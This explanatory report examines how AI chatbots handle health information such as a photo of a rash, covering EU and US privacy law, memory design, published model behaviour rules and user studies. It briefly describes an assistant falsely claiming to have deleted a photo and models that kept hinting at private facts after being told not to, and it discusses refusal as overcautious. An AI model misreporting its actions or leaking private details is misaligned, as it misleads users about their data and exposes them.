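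The analogy is weak for a chatbot provider that trains on its users' chats. The provider runs the service, knows that many people ask it about their health, and often has a typed question that identifies the subject. If it made no attempt to exclude health chats, it can hardly call a photo of a rash incidental. A provider that tried to screen out health chats but missed a few would have a better argument.

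For public pages, the guidelines suggest that developers could exclude personal data found in places where people can't reasonably be aware that it is accessible. A feed full of accidental posts seems to fit that description. Excluding its data would protect users even if nobody could tell which of them had posted deliberately.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments are not law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). On 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Reports that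 the Omnibus has passed may refer to its separate AI part, which was adopted on 29 June 2026 according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

The most disputed amendment would write AI into the rules on legitimate interest. The Commission called it Article 88c. The Council's presidency moved it into the non-binding introductory text in May 2026, then restored it in September as Article 88 bis. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that the amendment would make using personal data for AI automatically lawful and let companies train on old chats without asking.

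European Law Blog's analysis of the 2 October draft is more measured. That draft left the three-step test in place, but the blog warns that lawmakers would decide part of it in advance for every kind of AI. The clause also covers the operation of AI systems, including what users type and upload. On this reading, noyb overstates the immediate legal effect, though companies would probably find the test easier to pass.

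Health data would be treated differently. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council also supports a new Article 9 exception for sensitive data in AI development and operation, and that it added safeguards. In the October draft, the exception covered only leftover sensitive data, and the introductory text excluded data that people provide to an AI system while using it. If that limit survives, a company could not use the exception to train on the forearm photo and would still need explicit consent or another existing exception, even if training on ordinary chats became easier.

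### Why HIPAA rarely applies

The privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind only health insurers, companies that process health claims, healthcare providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically, and businesses that handle patient data for any of these. Whether the rules protect medical information therefore depends on who holds it, though many Americans assume that HIPAA protects all of theirs.

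HIPAA protects the forearm photo if the user sends it to a dermatologist through a hospital's website, but normally not if they send it to their personal ChatGPT account, because OpenAI is not acting for a doctor or insurer there. The same is true of lab results that a patient downloads from a hospital and uploads to a chatbot, though the hospital still has to protect its own copy. This is settled law, and it is why OpenAI can offer hospitals a contract on patient data that it does not offer consumers.

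The federal Health Breach Notification Rule requires some health apps outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC about breaches, including disclosures that users did not authorise. The rule applies to electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that the company manages mainly for the individual. A chatbot feature that connects to medical records could fit that definition, but it is much less clear that a general assistant with one photo of a rash would.

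### Washington's rules on collecting and sharing

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, comes closest to addressing the forearm example directly. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including diagnoses, symptoms and medication use. This expressly includes health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. An assistant that deduced pregnancy from a shopping list would therefore be handling protected health data.

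The act defines "collect" unusually broadly, to include retaining, inferring, deriving and otherwise processing health data. A company may collect the data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person requested. Answering the question about the rash easily fits the second option.

A saved memory is harder to justify as necessary for what the user requested. The company could argue that the user requested a personalised assistant, which needs memory. The user could reply that they requested one answer, which the assistant could give without saving anything. The user's reading seems better where memory is optional. Training is even harder to describe as necessary for the answer. These conclusions follow from the act's wording, but courts have had little chance to test them. The first private lawsuit under the act, filed against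 Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps.

Sharing health data with another company requires consent "separate and distinct" from the consent to collect it, unless the sharing is necessary for the requested service. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through deceptive design.

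This separation would matter for the chatbot sites that Bekos and colleagues found sending conversation titles to advertising trackers. A title such as "Red itchy rash on forearm", sent with the user's email address, looks like shared health data. Giving chats to contractors who label them on the provider's instructions generally does not count as sharing under the act, but the provider would still need a basis for using the chats in training.

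Washington also gives people a right to deletion that covers archives and backups, though a company can take up to six months to clear those. The company must also pass the request on to others that received the data. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act does not cover properly de-identified data, so a provider may argue that its training examples fall outside it. That argument is weaker if a photo shows an identifying scar or a pharmacy label.

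### California's right to limit use

California relies more on opting out. The California Consumer Privacy Act treats information that a company collects and analyses about a person's health as sensitive. People can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information to what they would reasonably expect for the service they requested, and to a few permitted purposes such as security. The company generally does not need consent first, so a user who never finds the option gets less protection than in Washington.

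The law also covers inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see such inferences, even when the company generated them internally. The right to deletion is worded more narrowly and covers information that the company collected *from* the person. A user therefore clearly has the right to ask the company to delete a photo, but the company might argue that a diagnosis made by its own assistant was not collected from the user.

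Since January 2025, the law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The European Board similarly does not treat a model as automatically anonymous. The law doesn't settle how a company should delete one person's information from a model.

California has its own version of purpose limitation, and its attorney general used it in July 2025 against Healthline, a health information website. Healthline had shared data with advertisers, including the titles of articles people read. Some titles suggested that the reader had a serious diagnosis. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. A chatbot's conversation title can reveal at least as much as an article title, though the case did not involve chats.

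### Broken promises and recent cases

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. It used its power over deception in the OkCupid case because the company had shared photos in a way its privacy policy ruled out. The FTC's earlier case against Everalbum, a photo storage app, is more relevant to deletion. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and facial recognition models it had developed using its users' pictures.

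The FTC's power here depends heavily on what a company has promised. Someone could argue from what Dash and colleagues found in users' memories that OpenAI's old assurance about health details was misleading, although its wording ("steered") is far from a guarantee. The warning that replaced it is more candid and leaves the FTC less to enforce.

Officials have begun to examine chatbots themselves. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, including their claims about confidentiality. The following month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they use personal information from conversations. Neither step was a finding that a company had broken the law.

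Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had not identified a proper legal ground for using people's data. The decision concerned the service as a whole, not a health inference from a photo.

A jury verdict in California may be more useful to people whose health chats reached advertising companies. In August 2025 jurors found that Meta had violated the state's wiretapping law by recording what women entered into Flo, a period-tracking app that contained Meta's software. A chatbot user could argue that a tracker violates the same law when it captures a question about a rash. The outcome would depend on what the tracker recorded and what the user had agreed to. The argument would not help against a provider that kept its own copy of the chat.

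## What should an assistant do when a user asks for such an inference?

When someone sends a photo of their own rash and asks what it is, the assistant should answer. Refusing does little to protect the user's privacy, because the photo is already in the chat. The harder decisions are what else to mention, whether to save anything, and what to tell the user about storage. Some of these depend on the model, and the rest depend on the company that runs it.

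### What the model can and can't control

The model writes the reply, so it determines whether to mention the sertraline box, which the user didn't ask about, and what to say if the user asks where the photo goes. In ChatGPT's older memory system, the model saves a note by calling a tool, so it can also reply without saving one.

The provider decides how long to keep logs, which chats go into training, who reviews them and what the sharing screen says. A model's discreet answers can't make up for a bad decision on any of these. Even if Meta's assistant had answered a question about a rash discreetly, the app would still have published the answer when the user tapped Post.

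ChatGPT's improved memory makes the division less clear, because a diagnosis could end up in its summary of past chats even if the model saved nothing while answering. To reliably keep the rash out of memory, OpenAI would have to design the memory system to exclude it, as well as instruct the model not to save it.

The assistant has to decide whether to mention the sertraline box. Sertraline can cause a rash, so ignoring the box could make the answer worse, but saying "you take an antidepressant" would assume that the box belongs to the user. A better reply is "Some medicines can cause rashes, including the one on the counter. Do you take it, or anything else?" This gives the user the relevant information and lets them say if the box is their partner's. If a payslip were on the counter instead, the assistant would have no reason to mention it.

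### Why the model should not promise deletion

If a user asks ChatGPT to delete a photo after looking at it, the reply "Done, I've deleted it" would probably be false. OpenAI says that asking ChatGPT to forget a saved memory doesn't remove mentions of the same fact from past conversations. The user has to delete the chat and the Library photo separately, and OpenAI may keep some data for a while after that.

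A false promise is worse than no answer, because a user who believes the photo is gone won't go looking for it.

An assistant that says "I won't remember this" may also be wrong. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Controls vary by plan and region, and a model may have learned an older version of the rules in training. An honest reply would be more limited: "I can remove the memory I saved about your rash. You can delete the chat from your history and the photo from Library. OpenAI may keep copies for a limited time."

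According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. A model that promised to delete something it can't delete would clearly go against that title. OpenAI could give the model a tool that displays delete buttons for the chat, the photo and the memory together, so that the model doesn't have to describe the settings.

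### Five ways to respond

| Response | What the assistant says or does | Benefit | Cost | Who might prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't assess photos of skin. A pharmacist or doctor can help." | There is no diagnosis to store or get wrong | The user gets no help, and the photo is still in the chat | Someone likely to put too much trust in a wrong answer |
| Answer and remember by default | "This looks most like contact dermatitis." It saves a note without asking | Later answers can build on this one | The note may be wrong or come up where the user doesn't want it | Someone with a long-term condition and their own account |
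| Answer and remember nothing | "This looks most like contact dermatitis. I haven't saved a memory of it, but the chat and photo are still in your account." | The diagnosis stays out of other conversations | The user has to explain again next time | Someone who shares an account or wants only one answer |
| Answer and ask before remembering | "This looks most like contact dermatitis. Should I remember it in case it comes back?" | The user decides after seeing the answer | The question interrupts, and people may agree without reading it | Someone who wants the assistant to remember some health facts but not others |
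| Answer inside a separate health space | It gives the same answer and keeps any note in that space | Health chats can use the history, and other chats can't | The user has to go there first, and sensitive records collect in one place | Someone who keeps track of symptoms, tests and medicines |

Assistants often misdiagnose skin photos, and a reassuring mistake could delay treatment. This is the best argument for refusing, but an assistant helps the user more by saying how unsure it is and which signs mean the user should see a doctor than by refusing.

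The case for remembering is strongest when the user has a chronic condition. For example, a user might tell the assistant in March that they have psoriasis, a long-term skin disease, and take methotrexate, a medicine that can weaken the immune system. In September they send a photo of a red, swollen patch on their leg and ask only whether it looks infected. If the assistant remembers the methotrexate, it can tell them to contact a doctor promptly, because infections can be more serious for people who take it, whereas otherwise it may suggest waiting a few days.

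The user told the assistant about the methotrexate, and that information will probably stay true for years. "Has contact dermatitis" is a guess from a photo, and the condition may clear up in weeks. If the user does want it on file, the note should say "possible contact dermatitis, from a photo, November 2026", so that the assistant doesn't later treat it as a confirmed diagnosis.

When people share an account, an assistant's memory can expose one person's private information to another. Hindustan Times describes a case in which one person uses a chatbot to polish a résumé, and the chatbot later mentions that person's career move when someone else on the account asks an unrelated question. If the first person had sent a photo of a genital rash, the same mistake could reveal an infection to a partner who shares the account.

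Asking before remembering doesn't fully solve this, because the assistant can't tell which partner answered "yes", and the transcript stays in the shared history anyway. A temporary chat suits the couple better if they open it before sending the photo. ChatGPT also has locked chats, and messages sent while a chat is locked don't personalise regular chats. But locking the chat is too late if ChatGPT has already remembered the diagnosis.

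For a one-off question, the best default is to answer and keep the diagnosis out of later chats. In ChatGPT, this default would have to cover both saved notes and what the service draws from past chats. The assistant should ask whether to remember the diagnosis only when there is a sign that remembering would help, such as a rash that keeps returning or a medicine the user takes every day. People are more likely to read these questions if they are rare. If the user ignores the question, the assistant should save nothing.

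Without remembering by default, some users would lose help such as ChatGPT's suggestion of an extra travel vaccination, which was based on a user's lab results. Supporters of the default can argue that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. The loss is limited, because users can still go back to the chat in their history, and those who want the assistant to remember more can give a standing instruction such as "remember my medicines and allergies".

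### ChatGPT Health and other ways to separate health information

OpenAI has built the fifth response as a product. ChatGPT Health, which is open only to certain users, lets them import medical records, test results and prescriptions from their healthcare providers. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of 29 June 2026 says that ChatGPT Health has its own memory, which the main ChatGPT account can't read. Users can search and delete these memories on a separate page.

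The separation works in only one direction, because ChatGPT Health can use memories from the main account, depending on the user's settings. It could therefore take into account a long-term medicine the user mentioned elsewhere, but it could also use a mistaken memory such as "has contact dermatitis".

The notice also covers a second service, Connect Health, whose conversations follow the main account's memory settings. The same forearm photo is therefore handled differently depending on where the user sends it.

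| | ChatGPT Health | Connect Health conversation | Ordinary chat on a personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Separate, though it can use memories from the main account | Follows the main account's settings | Follows the main account's settings |
| Training of ChatGPT's main models by default | No | No | Yes |
| Staff and contractor access | A limited number, to improve safety, unless the user opts out; other access for legal and security reasons | The same | May read content to improve models, unless the user opts out; other access for safety, support and legal reasons |

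Connect Health's promise about training doesn't cover memory, though users may assume it does. With memory on, a diagnosis from one of these conversations could come up in an unrelated chat. Someone who sends the photo in an ordinary chat, perhaps because they have never heard of ChatGPT Health, gets neither protection by default. OpenAI could narrow that gap by having ChatGPT offer to move the conversation when a user uploads a photo of a rash.

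Privacy advocates criticised ChatGPT Health when OpenAI announced it. In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out that HIPAA would not protect records shared with it and that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the separation between health information and ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI moved towards advertising.

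The June notice says that OpenAI keeps Health memories out of the main account and does not sell personal data, but it allows OpenAI to disclose information as part of a business transaction. The Record cited 23andMe, a genetic testing company whose customers' data went up for sale when it went bankrupt. Crawford also asked whether OpenAI would tell users about police requests. The notice permits disclosure when the law requires it but does not say whether OpenAI would tell the user.

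Keeping memories separate does not by itself protect them legally. In healthcare workspaces, for example, OpenAI lets staff who turn on improved memory confine it to a single project, but the company's agreement on patient data still doesn't cover the feature.

Anthropic separates memories by subject, not by where the conversation happens. By default, Claude leaves health out of memory wherever the user brings it up, which protects someone who asks about a rash in an ordinary chat without knowing about any special health area. This fails if Claude doesn't recognise that a detail is about health. "Has contact dermatitis" is easy to recognise, but "prefers fragrance-free soap" looks like a shopping preference. OpenAI avoids this problem for people who use ChatGPT Health, because everything they discuss there stays there.

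### What the published behaviour rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec gives more guidance on using a sensitive fact than on recording one. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under a new section, "Consider context carefully", models should use memory and personalisation proportionately and respect privacy and the user's control, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

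In one of the document's examples, a user has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the message should mention only dietary restrictions. This is much better than announcing the pregnancy, but a colleague could still guess the reason. In the study by Huang and colleagues, recipients often worked out a private fact from hints like this. Unless the restaurant needs to know about the restrictions, "Could we try somewhere else?" would reveal less.

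Another example is closer to the sertraline box. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old email shows that they have a severe peanut allergy they have never mentioned to the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes the three possible responses. Ordering without mentioning the allergy and adding an allergy note without asking are both bad. In the good response, the model mentions the email and asks whether to add a note. The user can override this default.

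The blogger thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases, which is a fair criticism here. A severe allergy can kill, so the model clearly has to raise it. An antidepressant beside a mild rash is less urgent and more private, and it may belong to someone else. Asking about the medicine still seems right, but only because it could explain the rash.

The Spec also lets the model use a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours when comparing job offers, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it, Infobae reports. Similarly, if the user comes back with another rash, the assistant could say, "I'm assuming this isn't the same patch as in November. Is that right?"

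These examples assume that the model already has the information. The rule most relevant to the earlier decision to record it is probably "Control and communicate side effects", which OpenAI added in September 2025 for models that act on a user's behalf. Under this rule, they should disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. A health note that nobody asked for is arguably a side effect of answering a question. The user can delete the note, so the rule may not require the model to mention it, but doing so would fit the rule's purpose.

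Google and Anthropic have narrower rules for their products. Google's rule against proactive assumptions about health still allows an assistant to answer a question about the rash. Of the three companies' current rules, only Anthropic's default clearly keeps a diagnosis out of memory. According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document relies on rules.

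Published rules are poor evidence of what a model will do. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec. The models Huang and colleagues tested also kept giving hints after being told not to overshare.

### Rewording the question

Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield, a tool that checks a question before ChatGPT receives it. The tool predicts what memory ChatGPT could create from the question, warns the user about anything sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. In one of their examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

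The researchers used two methods to adapt open models for this. They trained one version on about 87 examples from five users and put ten examples in the other's instructions. They tested both on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o judged that the new wording revealed less about the user in 94.4% of cases for the trained version and 100% for the other. Two of the researchers put the figures at 100% for the trained version and 95.8% for the other.

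They also judged that the reworded questions remained useful in 87% of cases for the trained version and 91% for the other. An automatic comparison, which scored how closely each answer matched ChatGPT's original answer (1 being the highest), was less favourable. Answers to the original question, asked without the earlier conversation, scored 0.79, while answers to the reworded questions scored 0.57 and 0.63. The researchers consider these scores comparable, but the drop is large enough to matter for a medical question.

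One reworded version of the diabetes question from the woman whose HbA1c result ChatGPT had saved asked whether "someone" with her symptoms and a high result could have the disease. It left out her age and weight, which both affect the risk. The trained model's version still referred to the "user", so it protected her less than the percentages suggest.

Attribution Shield works on text, and a question like "What is this rash?" has almost nothing personal to remove. The private details are in the photo. The closest equivalent is cropping out the background, such as the user's kitchen, but that doesn't stop the assistant from saving the diagnosis.

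### A privacy panel before sending

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a warning that appears when the user presses send. Ten computer science students used a simulated version of ChatGPT for two sessions of about an hour each. They summarised emails, searched contracts and did similar tasks with documents that contained invented personal details. The researchers didn't tell the students the study was about privacy.

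In the second session, a panel highlighted details such as names, addresses and social security numbers. Students could remove each one, replace it with a fake or, for addresses and dates of birth, make it less specific. The panel also had shortcuts to the training and memory settings. Students could ignore the panel and send the message anyway.

Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none opened either setting. With the panel, eight of the nine who tried to send most of their material hid at least some of the highlighted details. Eight students noticed the two settings, and five used at least one.

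Students were much less willing to turn off memory than to opt out of training. Four opted out of training, but only two turned memory off, and both misunderstood or doubted what turning it off would do. Most kept it on because it saved them from repeating themselves and they expected better answers. If people using real assistants feel the same way, a prompt that offers only "memory on" or "memory off" will leave most health notes in place. Asking whether to keep one particular diagnosis would let them refuse without losing the rest of memory's benefits.

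The panel also seems to have led some students to think it had caught everything. The researchers had designed it to ignore health and financial details, to see whether students would protect these themselves. Only one student looked for information the panel had missed, although a note warned that it might not catch everything. A panel that detected the name on the medicine box but missed the sertraline could have the same effect.

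The study by Nezhad and colleagues included only ten students, all from one university, so it can't show how common any of this is. Every student used the panel in the second session, so some of the change could have come from practice. The documents weren't the students' own, and none of the tasks involved asking about a photo of their body. The simulated memory held only the last seven messages, so turning it off disrupted the current task. In ChatGPT, the memory setting mainly affects later conversations, so people might be more willing to turn it off.

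The wording of a prompt can change the decision too. One student said they would opt out of training, but decided to keep sharing after reading the description, which matched ChatGPT's own. The researchers noted that this description emphasised the benefits of sharing and did not immediately mention the privacy risks. A prompt about a health photo should therefore state what the assistant would save, where that information might come up again, and how saving it could help.
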